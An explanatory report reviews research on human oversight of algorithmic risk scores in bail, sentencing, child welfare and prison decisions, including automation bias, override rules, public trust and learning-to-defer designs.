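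Participants committed to an estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so their own first guess could also act as an anchor. That may be one reason they left most of their predictions unchanged, although guesses already close to the algorithm's needed no revision. As the experiment went on, many participants' first guesses moved closer to the algorithm's. They seem to have learned how it rated people, as Dane County's commissioners may have done in the cases where they had no printout.

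### Does a score make risk count for more?

A score could change people's decisions without changing their estimates of risk. A judge who sees a risk score in every case might start to give risk more weight than a defendant's liberty or family. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this with 2,140 people recruited online.

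About half of the participants considered whether to detain defendants before trial, and the rest considered whether to approve government loans for home improvements. Within each half, some participants estimated risk while others made decisions, and some people in each of these groups saw a score. The researchers did not ask anyone to do both, because asking about risk would have drawn attention to it. Instead, they used the average estimate from those who estimated risk to represent what those who made decisions believed about the same person.

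The table gives the chance of an unfavourable decision at a given level of perceived risk, according to the study's statistical model.

| Decision | Perceived risk | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detain a defendant | 30% | 28% | 22% |
| Detain a defendant | 60% | 70% | 79% |
| Reject a loan | 30% | 9% | 19% |

In the bail cases, people who saw a score distinguished more sharply between low and high risk. In simulations, this reduced detention by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, widening the gap between them. In the loan cases, the score lowered the average estimate of risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, yet participants rejected about as many applications as before. Green and Chen conclude that the score made them more cautious.

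Participants did not seem to notice any change. Those who had seen a score were less likely to say that decisions should depend on risk.

Other explanations are possible because the researchers inferred decision-makers' beliefs from other people's predictions. Without a score, people may disagree more about the same defendant, so the average estimate would reflect each person's belief less accurately. If seeing a score made their estimates more similar, decisions would look more closely tied to risk even if nobody gave risk more weight. In the loan cases, participants may have had little idea what a normal default rate was. Seeing a score could have led them to write "24%" instead of "38%" without changing their view of which applicants were more likely to repay.

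The most direct experimental evidence on judges comes from Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), who asked 340 judges to make simulated sentencing decisions. Green and Chen report that adding a risk assessment made judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one. The judges may have interpreted the assessment in light of their existing beliefs about poverty and crime. Neither anchoring nor automation bias readily explains why the same kind of information moved them in opposite directions. The experiment cannot show whether the assessment changed the judges' estimates of risk or the weight they gave to risk.

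### Child welfare staff with wrong scores

The strongest field evidence that people can correct a tool's errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone phones the county's hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send it for investigation. In August 2016 the county began showing these workers a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would later place a child outside the home or receive another report about that child. If the score for placement was 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

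A technical fault often made the tool's database queries return zeros instead of the true values, so a family with a long history could be scored as if it had none. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) list the displayed and correct scores for 10,946 reports up to December 2017 in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a reanalysis with the same main title as the 2020 paper. By their counts, the displayed score was exactly right in 22% of reports, too low in 53% and too high in 24%. Most errors were small, but 69% of the reports that should have needed a supervisor's approval to close appeared without that requirement.

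The tool used administrative records on matters such as earlier child welfare cases, benefits, criminal justice and mental health, and had no access to what the caller had said. Call workers had the caller's account and could still look up the family's correct history in the records system.

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared reports with similar displayed scores. The table covers those for which the screen showed a score from 11 to 15.

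| Displayed score | Reports that workers sent for investigation | Investigations that led to services for the family |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

If workers had followed the displayed score blindly, they would have investigated both groups at the same rate. They also investigated the reports that should have needed a supervisor's approval at about the same rate whatever score the tool displayed, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low. This is good evidence that they avoided many omission errors.

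This is weaker evidence that workers noticed the scores were wrong, because a worker who ignored the score and relied on the call and the records would have produced the same pattern. Workers did not ignore the tool altogether, since their decisions became more closely aligned with the correct scores after it arrived. They investigated 71% of the reports that the correct score would have marked for supervisor approval, up from 58% before the tool. But the requirement was missing from most of these reports, so it cannot explain the whole increase. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that many displayed scores were still fairly high, and that the tool may have made workers pay more attention to families' histories in general.

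The fault also did not affect families at random. Families whose scores were too low were more likely to need services than other families with the same correct score. Workers may therefore have been responding to dangers that even a correct score would not have reflected. That would be a valuable use of private information, but it is different from noticing that a score was miscalculated.

The workers also do not seem to have detected the fault itself. They made sensible decisions in individual cases while the tool kept producing wrong scores, and the county discovered the problem only later. Human review can therefore protect a family from an error without revealing that the tool is faulty.

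### Scores that were too high

It is less clear that workers could resist scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers investigated 66% of all reports that needed a supervisor's approval to close, but only 57% of those where the requirement appeared by mistake. The researchers took this as a sign that workers were avoiding commission errors, in which a person follows a mistaken recommendation.

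The reanalysis makes a more demanding comparison between reports with a mistaken requirement and similar reports without one. Workers seemed more likely to investigate the reports with the mistaken requirement, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. This pattern suggests automation bias, or perhaps just reluctance to ask a supervisor for approval. Fogliato and colleagues had only 41 such reports, too few for a firm conclusion.

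The workers' discretion also narrowed a racial gap in investigations. They investigated 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of other reports. If the county had chosen the same number of cases using only the displayed scores, the rates would have been 66% and 51%. In Green and Chen's experiment, however, members of the public departed from a score in ways that disadvantaged Black defendants, so human discretion can either reduce or increase racial disparities.

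### Caseworkers who explained the scores away

Researchers cannot tell from decisions alone why people accept or reject a score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) collected more direct evidence for *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* by transcribing 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be living outside the home within two years. These teams discussed each report before looking at the score.

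When the score agreed with their view, the caseworkers accepted it. The researchers found no case in which anyone questioned a score that supported the team's decision. Caseworkers found scores near the middle of the scale unhelpful, and one called them "useless".

When a score contradicted caseworkers' judgment, they usually looked for reasons the tool was wrong. They argued that it gave too much weight to family history or to things like drinking, or that it had too little information about the present situation. Some of these reasons may have been good. One team thought a score was too high because it reflected allegations against a parent with whom the child did not stay overnight. Other reasons were based on guesses about how the tool worked. For example, caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the tool did not use them.

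Only two decisions changed because of a score. In one, a team reconsidered a child's cuts after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 led a caseworker to alert colleagues who already had an open report on the child. Both changes were towards intervention. Across the reports, the researchers found no significant relationship between the scores and the teams' decisions.

These caseworkers showed little sign of automation bias. They may instead have anchored on their own first conclusion, which they had reached before the score appeared. The study does not follow what happened to the children, so it cannot show whether the caseworkers were right to dismiss the scores. But they checked only the scores they disagreed with, so if a team and the tool both underestimated a danger, the score would make the team more confident in its mistake.

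The results may also reflect that the tool was new and that its forecast was only indirectly relevant to the caseworkers' decision. They had to decide whether one report needed investigation, while the tool predicted placement over two years.

Unlike the Allegheny study, a trial of a similar score in Northampton County provides evidence that staff with a score achieved better results than staff without one. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports this randomised trial of 4,752 child-welfare referrals, which tested showing supervisors a score beside the usual case records. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial disparities.

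### How much of this applies to courts?

Experiments with the public are better for identifying possible problems than for estimating how common they are among judges. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) points out that online participants do not represent experts and make predictions rather than real decisions. Green and Chen reply that judges have many of the same cognitive biases as other people. Some laboratory findings resemble what researchers have seen in court. In Kentucky, for example, judges responded differently to similar scores for Black and white defendants.

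Child welfare staff are a closer match to judges because they have training and make decisions with serious consequences. However, a call worker who refers a report is asking someone else to investigate, while a judge who detains a defendant takes away that person's liberty at once.

The errors in Allegheny County were also unusually easy to correct, because a worker could open the records and see that a family had a history. Nobody can check a forecast about Daniel's future this way, so the Allegheny results are better evidence for checking the facts behind a score than for letting judges override it.

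Bushway, Owens and Piehl studied miscalculated sentencing recommendations in Maryland. According to Fogliato and colleagues, judges there tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but became more lenient when recommendations for violent offences were mistakenly too low. Allegheny's workers, by contrast, were better at correcting scores that were too low, which suggests that people who are good at catching errors in one direction may not be good at catching them in the other.

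De-Arteaga and colleagues think several conditions helped the Allegheny workers, although they could not test them separately. Besides the score, the workers had the original records and time to read them. They also had information of their own from the call, and many had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Access to the records matters even when the tool works properly. In Grimon and Mills's *Better Together?* (2025), a child welfare experiment covering 4,681 families, the score also summarised past records that staff could already consult.

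Many courts lack some of these conditions. Hearings in the bail override study lasted less than five minutes, whereas Douglas County's teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report. A PSA report lists the nine facts behind its scores, which could help a judge or defence lawyer spot a conviction that belongs to someone else. Allegheny's screen showed no such list. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list might have exposed the fault, but might also have led workers not to open the original records.

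Experience may be the hardest condition to preserve. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start work after a tool is introduced will be as good at reading the raw records as those who started before. The courts in the bail override study had used scores for over a decade, so their newer judges may never have made a bail decision without one.

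## Does a human in the loop make people trust the decision?

Members of the public think a decision is somewhat fairer when a person reviews a machine's output than when the machine decides alone. In the experiment that tested this most directly, human review raised fairness ratings by 0.2 to 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, depending on how much work the reviewer did. This benefits a court only if its reviewers deserve the extra confidence.

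Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour, and people can have one without the other. Catalan prison staff, for example, seem to accept nearly all of RisCanvi's results, although auditors reported that many staff distrust it. Trust is warranted if it matches how well a system works, so a defendant's trust in a judge who never reads the file is unwarranted.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, notes that studies of automated decisions often define trust incompletely or not at all. Many measure perceived fairness instead, partly because research by Tom Tyler and others suggests that people are more willing to obey the law when they think its procedures are fair. But a higher fairness rating in a survey doesn't show that defendants are more likely to turn up to court.

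### Human judges and machine judges

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked 1,710 Americans to read about John Smith, a fictional man who loses a case. Depending on the version, he fails to get a refund for a camera, has to stay in jail before a drug trial, or receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter. They randomly varied whether a person or an algorithm made the decision, whether John could speak at a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. When the algorithm was deciding and John had a hearing, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words.

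Participants rated the procedure 0.47 points lower when an algorithm decided. The gap did not clearly differ between the three cases, although sentencing requires more moral judgement than a dispute over a camera. In a second experiment, which had 5,086 participants and used only the bail case, the gap was 0.58 points.

| Average fairness rating for the bail decision (1 to 7) | No hearing | Hearing |
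|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 |

On average, a hearing raised the rating by 0.29 points and understandable reasoning raised it by 0.30. Together they raised it about as much as having a human judge did. The hearing seemed to raise the algorithm's rating less than the human judge's, but that difference could be due to chance.

A feature in The Nation (2026) argues that machine judges cannot reproduce the feeling of having someone listen to your argument. Participants in the experiment did think a hearing before a machine was better than none. But they were reading about John's hearing, and people who had to plead with a computer for their own freedom might feel differently.

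Chen and colleagues also found that participants' beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap than their beliefs about whether John had a voice or whether the judge understood him. The researchers suggest that the gap could shrink if people saw evidence that algorithms were more accurate. But they had already told participants that the algorithm could predict flight and reoffending "to a very high degree of accuracy", which would overstate the accuracy of any tool now in use.

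No participant read about a judge who reviews a tool's score, which is what happens in court. The half-point gap is therefore an estimate of what people think they lose when a machine replaces a judge. The gain from having a judge review the score could be smaller or larger.

### What adding a person gains

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, tested that gain with 1,598 Americans recruited online. Each participant read about three government decisions: where to send police patrols, which pupils a school should admit, and where to settle refugees. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four arrangements. Two of these combined a person with an algorithm, and in both the person had the final say.

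| Who decides | Fairness (1 to 7) | Expected accuracy (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A person who sees the algorithm's assessment and always makes their own | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A person who usually relies on the algorithm and only sometimes makes their own assessment | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.83 |

Adding a person who always analysed the case raised the average fairness rating by 0.56 points, while adding a person who usually went along with the algorithm raised it by 0.20. Both gains are modest compared with the spread of participants' ratings, which typically varied by about 1.5 points around the average.

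Courts usually start with a judge and add a tool, so the comparison with a person working alone is more useful to them. Against that baseline, adding the tool raised the rating by 0.31 points if the person still analysed every case, and left it about the same if the person mostly deferred to the tool. People seem willing to accept a good deal of delegation as long as a person stays formally in charge.

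It is uncertain whether this applies to bail. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite Simmons (2018), who surveyed 600 people and found no difference in how fair they considered judges' bail decisions made with or without a computer program. They also cite a 2018 study by Wang in which a representative sample of Americans liked algorithms in bail decisions less than other expert procedures. Their own participants were also unusual in that 63% were men and almost 80% had a college or professional degree.

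A human decision-maker may also reassure people less when they distrust the institution. Participants rated decisions by a person alone lower in the policing case than in the other two. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also describe an experiment by Miller and Keiser (2021) in which Black participants preferred automated red-light cameras to a police officer if a picture suggested that the local force had too few Black officers. A defendant who expects a judge to be prejudiced could likewise worry about the judge's power to override a score.

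The two main experiments gave conflicting results on why people dislike an algorithm that decides alone. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that expected accuracy helped explain why people preferred the arrangement with full human analysis, but not why they rated the algorithm alone so poorly. If this finding is right, publishing accuracy figures would do little to make people accept an algorithm that decides alone. But Hermstrüwer and Langenbach did not ask about thoroughness, which was part of the explanation in the earlier experiment.

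### Does the tool's own fairness matter more?

Human review may have less effect on trust than how the algorithm treats people. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) compared reactions to four types of bail algorithm. The type of algorithm accounted for about 24% of the variation in fairness ratings and 17% in trust, after allowing for political views, which accounted for 1 to 2%. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, the difference between the best and worst arrangements accounted for roughly 2% of the variation in fairness ratings.

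This comparison is rough because the studies asked about different things. Defendants also rarely know whether a tool is fair, but they can see a judge in the room, so they may have to assess the system by the judge's presence even though the tool's fairness matters more.

The type of decision also matters. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, people consider algorithms about as fair as humans for mechanical tasks such as scheduling, but less fair for tasks such as hiring, where they think a machine lacks intuition and treats people as less than human. Bail decisions have elements of both, since they involve a statistical forecast and a judgment about someone's liberty. Nearly all the evidence on how citizens perceive algorithmic fairness comes from Western democracies, according to the same review.

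The participants in all of these experiments were members of the public considering imaginary cases, so the results offer little evidence about defendants' trust. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that people had similar preferences whether they imagined the procedure applying to themselves or to the public. But a defendant who is actually in jail may care more about getting out than about who made the decision.

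### Professionals who distrust a tool may still follow it

*Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) measured trust and reliance among 1,019 Americans with experience in policing or law. Most were lawyers, law students, paralegals or police, and only about 29 had been judges.

Participants read short profiles of eight real defendants from Broward County and estimated each person's chance of committing another felony within two years. They then received advice and could revise their estimates. The researchers randomly varied the stated source of the advice, which was an algorithm, a judge with more than ten years' experience, or a survey of 286 people like the participants. The advice was the same in each case, so any difference in response came from the stated source.

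They measured reliance much as Green and Chen measured a score's influence, but started from each person's own first estimate instead of a group average. If an officer first estimated Daniel's risk at 25%, then read advice of 45% and revised the estimate to 33%, the officer would have moved 8 of the 20 percentage points toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.4.

Participants mostly trusted themselves, and 79% gave the advice a weight below 0.5. But they gave about 6% more weight to advice from the algorithm than to the same advice from the judge, and about 12% more to the judge than to the survey. The difference between the algorithm and the judge is not very certain, because it was too small to detect when the researchers measured only how close the final estimates were to the advice. In an earlier experiment by Kennedy and others, a national sample of the public also gave the algorithm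 about 6% more weight than the judge.

What participants said about the algorithm often conflicted with how they used it. One participant said they did not trust it because "I have no idea what it's calculating", but gave it slightly more weight than other sources. Another wrote that algorithms were not very reliable for human behaviour, then changed every estimate to match the algorithm's. Two people who said they trusted the algorithm gave it less weight than average. These are individual examples, but Kennedy and colleagues also cite earlier research that found surprisingly little correlation between how much people say they trust a computer system and how much they use it.

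To find out whether people depend on a tool too much or too little, a court would need to compare their decisions with the tool's scores, because a staff survey can't show this.

The experiment also doesn't show that this reliance was warranted. Participants had no way to check the algorithm's record, and in Green and Chen's experiment, people's ratings of a tool's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on their cases. Judges may be less willing than survey participants to follow advice. *Ghosting the Machine* describes how Pennsylvania's judges mostly ignored their sentencing tool. Survey participants are shown the advice and face no consequences for following it.

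### Public defenders who barely used a more accurate tool

*Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms* (Abrams, Collopy and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers gave public defenders, who represent people who cannot afford a lawyer, software that predicted the sentence a client would receive. The defenders had expressed strong interest beforehand, and tests showed that the algorithm predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it too little for the researchers to measure any effect on sentencing.

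To find out why, the team, which included Megan Stevenson, used interviews and a quiz in which lawyers made their own predictions. They identified three obstacles. Lawyers were reluctant to change how they worked for a benefit they doubted. Some distrusted an algorithm that lacked information they had. The software's design also raised difficult ethical questions, which could reduce trust.

The second obstacle is private information. Here, the lawyers had information that the algorithm lacked, but it did not make their predictions better than the algorithm's overall.

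Low use is weak evidence of distrust, because a busy lawyer could trust the software and still never open it. The software also predicted judges' sentences rather than clients' conduct, so the lawyers were not responding to a risk score used against their clients.

That is a different role, and a court should not want people in it to trust the scores too much. A defence lawyer who trusted every score would never discover that Daniel's missed hearing had an explanation or that a listed conviction belonged to someone else. None of these experiments tested whether lawyers challenge wrong scores more often than correct ones, which would be more useful to know.

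### Can oversight earn trust it does not deserve?

Suppose a county uses a risk tool that the public distrusts. The county announces that a judge will review every score, and public confidence rises. But the judges approve most recommendations without reading the file, or override them in the wrong cases. Decisions are no better, yet people are more willing to accept them, and officials have less reason to fix the tool.

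Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's results support the claim that even light oversight raises perceived fairness, since adding a reviewer who usually relied on the algorithm still raised it by 0.20 points. Participants also expected the most accurate results when a person analysed every case alongside the algorithm. That expectation would often be wrong, because overrides by judges and probation officers have often reduced accuracy, although Dane County's commissioners did better than their tool's recommendations.

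However, people do not value all oversight equally. Participants rated the reviewer who mostly deferred 0.36 points lower than the one who always reviewed carefully. They could tell the two apart because the researchers had told them how each reviewer behaved. A defendant normally sees only a judge announcing a decision, and cannot tell whether the judge spent 20 minutes or 20 seconds on the file. In real courts, superficial review could therefore earn as much trust as careful review.

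The last step, in which public confidence takes the pressure off officials to improve the tool, is plausible but untested in these studies.

Most of the debate about human oversight concerns whether the professional using a system exercises good judgement. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that it also matters whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and change it. Ji is mainly concerned with choices such as careers, but the point also applies to bail, where a judge could use a score well without the defendant ever learning that it existed.

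### Someone to address and appeal to

One reply is that having a named judge is valuable whether or not the judge overrides the tool accurately. The legal theorist Lon Fuller argued that courts differ from other ways of settling disputes because the people affected can present evidence and reasoned arguments. Jeremy Waldron similarly argues that legal procedures respect people by treating them as having their own view of how the law applies to them.

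The experiments support part of this reply. Participants rated a decision as fairer when there was a hearing, even though John always lost. But a hearing also made the decision seem fairer when the judge was a machine, so the ratings do not show that people value a hearing only if a person is listening.

A hearing can also create unwarranted trust. In the city that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied, judges generally made their decisions before the hearing. The chance to speak could have reassured a defendant there even though it made no difference to the decision.

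Naming a decision-maker also does not ensure that this person will take responsibility for the decision. A defendant may have someone to address, but Esthappan and Riley both found that this person can blame the computer.

These experiments did not test the part of the reply about the right to appeal, since none varied whether John could challenge the decision. That right has practical value, since Loomis's appeal led to Wisconsin's limits on COMPAS even though he lost. But an appeal may not catch a judge's mistaken account of how much the score mattered.

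## Which designs could make human oversight work?

Courts have run trials of risk scores but have hardly tested different ways of overseeing them. In Dane County and Utah, judges received the PSA's scores and a recommendation together in a random half of cases. The trials did not vary what reasons judges had to give or who checked their overrides. Evidence on these design choices comes mostly from laboratory experiments, studies of other agencies, and comparisons between places with different rules.

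### What the judge sees, and when

A court can show judges a risk score alone or add a recommendation. Kentucky's recommendations made judges more lenient, so adding one is an effective way to pursue a goal such as reducing cash bail. But if the grid that turns scores into recommendations is badly designed, it can push judges in the wrong direction just as effectively.

A county that wants to reduce detention could have its tool recommend release for some people and make no recommendation for the rest. Judges could then cite the tool to defend a release but not a detention. But some judges may treat a missing recommendation as a warning. No court appears to have run a randomised comparison of a score alone with a score and a recommendation.

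Another option is to make judges record their own estimate before they see the score, so that they cannot anchor on it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites laboratory experiments in which this step improved people's use of an algorithm. But judges can also anchor on their own first estimate. The caseworkers in Douglas County discussed each report before they saw its score, and then mostly explained away the scores they disagreed with.

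Recording an estimate would take little effort where judges work from a screen. In Utah, judges read the file and enter their decisions in an online system, which could prompt them for an estimate before it displays the PSA. It would be harder in a live hearing, where a lawyer might mention the score first. A court could also use the estimates to see how far the score moved each judge and whether the change was an improvement. Nobody seems to have tested this in a court.

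Courts could also show how uncertain a score is and which facts it leaves out. Daniel's printout might include a note that PSA scores do not reflect why someone missed a hearing, which would give the judge a reason to ask. Imai and colleagues report that Utah's printout already listed the events behind each of the nine facts, so a judge could trace a point to a particular missed hearing.

Research on explanations gives some reason for caution. Green cites experiments in which explaining an algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong, and one in which people who could see how a model worked became worse at catching its errors. But a list of missing facts, unlike an explanation of the formula, is meant to direct attention to things outside the score. Courts have not tested such a list, and it might still fail if judges stop reading text that appears on every printout,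 or if it encourages them to give weight to facts that predict nothing.

### What an override requires

A duty to give written reasons discourages the decisions it covers, so a court that wants more leniency could require reasons only for overrides that make the outcome harsher. Requiring reasons for every decision favours neither leniency nor harshness, but it takes more time: one minute of writing would take up a fifth of a five-minute hearing.

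The reasons must also be specific to have any effect. Kentucky accepted "flight risk" as an explanation, which a judge could give in almost any case. Green lists written justifications and supervisor approval among the safeguards that agencies already use but researchers still need to evaluate.

In federal probation, supervisors had to approve officers' overrides, but the overrides still made risk levels less accurate. A supervisor who reads the officer's argument first may simply agree, and may share the officer's fear of blame. A second reviewer who did not know the first decision would be more independent, but would also have to read the whole file. That extra work might be reasonable only for decisions that put someone in jail.

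A review also achieves little if other people keep using the original score. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) cites press reports of several cases in Catalonia in which prison staff lowered a high RisCanvi result and justified the change, but prosecutors then cited the original result to oppose parole. A court therefore needs a rule about which result goes into the file.

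Some agencies limit how often staff may override a tool, but Virginia's officers could get around their 15% limit. Some official guidance in Europe instead pushes staff to override more often. Green found documents from data protection regulators warning that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. An officer could follow either the limit or the guidance and still override the wrong cases.

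Restricting the grounds for overrides would make more sense than restricting their number. An agency could reject overrides based on factors that the tool already counts, such as a drug problem. It could also abolish policy overrides that make risk levels less accurate, such as the federal rule for sex offenders. Researchers have not tested these limits in courts, although the evidence on double-counting supports them.

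### Feedback and proven skill

In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, feedback made laypeople's predictions of violent crime much more accurate. A court could give judges similar feedback, but only about people they had released. Judges would learn when someone they released committed a crime, but not when they had detained someone needlessly, so the feedback could make them harsher.

Reporting rates instead of individual cases might reduce this problem. A judge could learn, for example, that 31 of the 40 people they released with a score of 5 came back to court and were not rearrested. The feedback could also show what happened when more lenient colleagues released similar people. It would arrive months after the decisions, and again no field trial in courts seems to have tested it.

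A court could also give more discretion to judges who have shown that they use it well. Some judges seem to improve on the tool, but identifying them takes years of records. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) describes a more elaborate method, in which a model estimates which of several reviewers is most likely to be right about each case, then assigns cases within the limits of each person's workload. The method can learn from records in which only one person decided each case, which is the kind courts have.

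However, assigning cases by skill would end the rota that makes judges' caseloads comparable. The court could then no longer tell whether a judge's good results came from skill or from easier cases. It could solve this by keeping a random share of cases on the rota. Defendants might still object to having their judge picked by formula, and the approach has not been tested in courts.

### Passing uncertain cases to a person

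In learning to defer, a tool decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a person. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed it as an improvement on rejection learning, in which a tool passes a case to a person whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level. This rule doesn't account for how accurate the person is. If the tool is unsure about a group of defendants but the judge predicts their behavior even less accurately, the tool should keep those cases.

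Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved which rule makes the fewest errors when all errors count equally. For a case with recorded facts x, the tool should defer if

P(person is right | x) ≥ P(tool is right | x).

A well-calibrated tool that puts the chance of misconduct at 20% would predict that the defendant will avoid misconduct, and it would be right 80% of the time. It should pass the case to the judge only if the judge is right at least 80% of the time about defendants with the same recorded facts. The judge's accuracy can reflect private information that the tool never sees.

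The table shows how this works for 300 invented defendants in three groups of 100. The rejection rule refers a case to a person whenever the tool's confidence is below 70%.

| Group | Tool is right | Judge is right | Rejection learning uses | Learning to defer uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No criminal record | 92% | 85% | Tool | Tool |
| Missed hearings with disputed reasons | 55% | 65% | Judge | Judge |
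| Serious charge but short record | 60% | 50% | Judge | Tool |

The tool alone would make 93 errors and the judge alone 100. Rejection learning would also make 93, because the judge would avoid as many errors in the second group as they would add in the third. Learning to defer would make 83.

Mozannar and Sontag's method can also account for the person's time. If the court counted a hearing as equivalent to 0.12 of an error, the tool would keep the second group as well, because the judge's advantage there is only 10 percentage points. They also recommend training the prediction and deferral rules together, because a simple formula cannot predict every case well and should focus on the cases that people handle badly.

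The evidence so far comes from outside courtrooms. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on images, offensive language and chest X-rays, partly with simulated experts. Madras and colleagues used data on people assessed with COMPAS, but simulated three decision-makers, one highly accurate, one strongly biased and one inconsistent. They found that letting the model defer to a decision-maker could make the whole system more accurate or fairer. Real judges' errors may be harder to predict than those of simulated decision-makers.

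The selective labels problem would also make it hard for a court to work out when its judges are right. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) applies five methods of filling in the missing outcomes and notes that all such methods depend on assumptions nobody can verify. If the assumptions were wrong, the deferral rule could send cases to the wrong decision-maker. Researchers are still extending learning to defer. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), for example, cites work on missing records of experts' decisions and on conditions that change over time.

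The law is another obstacle, since no person would decide the cases assigned to the tool. A court might be able to release low-risk people automatically, which the Partnership on AI thought could be reasonable, and send everyone else to a judge. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that New York's judges had particular trouble with high-risk defendants. The most accurate rule could therefore assign the tool the cases in which the law is most likely to require a judge.

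A court could avoid this conflict by having judges decide every case and using the deferral rule only to set how much time each case gets. A judge might spend 5 minutes on a clear case and 20 on one where the judge is likely to improve on the tool. Daniel would then have more time to explain his hospital stay. This version is also untested.

### When equally accurate models disagree

A prisoner's risk score can depend on an agency's arbitrary choice between formulas that predict about equally well. For example, three of five such formulas might predict that a prisoner will reoffend, while the other two predict that the same prisoner will not.

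Singh and Castillo studied how often this happens, using records of 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons between 2010 and 2019. They defined a reoffender as someone who committed a crime within five years of release and returned to prison for it. They then searched for simple scoring formulas that used RisCanvi's 43 facts, had similar accuracy and kept differences in error rates between groups small. They also required that progress in rehabilitation never raise a person's score.

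The search produced 78 formulas. When Singh and Castillo tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019, two formulas picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people on average. All 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of people, and most of the differing predictions were for people close to the cutoff.

The Catalan formulas agreed much more often than their similar accuracy guarantees. If two formulas were each wrong about 30% of people but never about the same person, they would disagree about 60%. The Catalan formulas mostly made the same mistakes, even though they weighted the facts quite differently.

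Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest score that any of the 78 formulas produces, so someone would count as a likely reoffender only if all 78 classified them that way. They base this on the legal principle that doubt should benefit the accused. They describe the policy as a "built-in appeal" that requires no objection from the prisoner, because prisoners usually cannot discover that an equally good formula would have given them a lower score.

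The study's error rates imply the following results for 1,000 released people, of whom 290 reoffend.

| Method | People predicted to reoffend | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi's current formula | 83 | 37 | 244 |
| One new formula, on average | 546 | 305 | 49 |
| Lowest score from the 78 formulas | 397 | 197 | 90 |

Compared with a single new formula, the lowest-score policy spares 108 people a false positive but misses 41 more reoffenders. Singh and Castillo emphasise that it would still miss far fewer reoffenders than RisCanvi does now. But it would also raise the number of people labelled as likely reoffenders to nearly five times the current figure. A prisoner would be better off under this policy than under one of the new formulas, but could easily be worse off than today.

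The new formulas predicted too much reoffending in 2019, partly because the training data from later years included people who had reoffended but not people who hadn't. Almost any adjustment towards lower risk would therefore have reduced false positives, so part of the policy's success has little to do with disagreement. Singh and Castillo compared their policy with averaging the formulas, picking one at random and using the highest score. A single formula with a higher cutoff might have done about as well.

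An agency could also have staff spend more time reviewing the roughly 30% of people about whom the formulas disagree. However, agreement would not prove that a score was right, since all 78 formulas use the same facts. If 78 versions of the PSA assessed Daniel, every one could count his missed hearing, and none would have information about the hospital. Singh and Castillo did not test their policy with prison staff, and say this should be done before an agency relies on it.

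### Does human oversight excuse bad tools?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that better oversight of individual decisions cannot solve the main problem. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. According to Green, these policies assume that people can correct an algorithm's mistakes, but most of the evidence suggests that they cannot reliably do this.

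Green's second criticism is that promising human review makes it easier for agencies to adopt a poor tool. One of the main examples is the Loomis ruling, which allowed judges to use COMPAS as long as the score did not determine the sentence. Green considers this contradictory. If a score never changes a decision, there is no reason to use it, and if it does, warnings and discretion do not make it more accurate.

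Human review also gives managers and suppliers someone else to blame. After facial recognition software in Detroit led police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind it and the police chief blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

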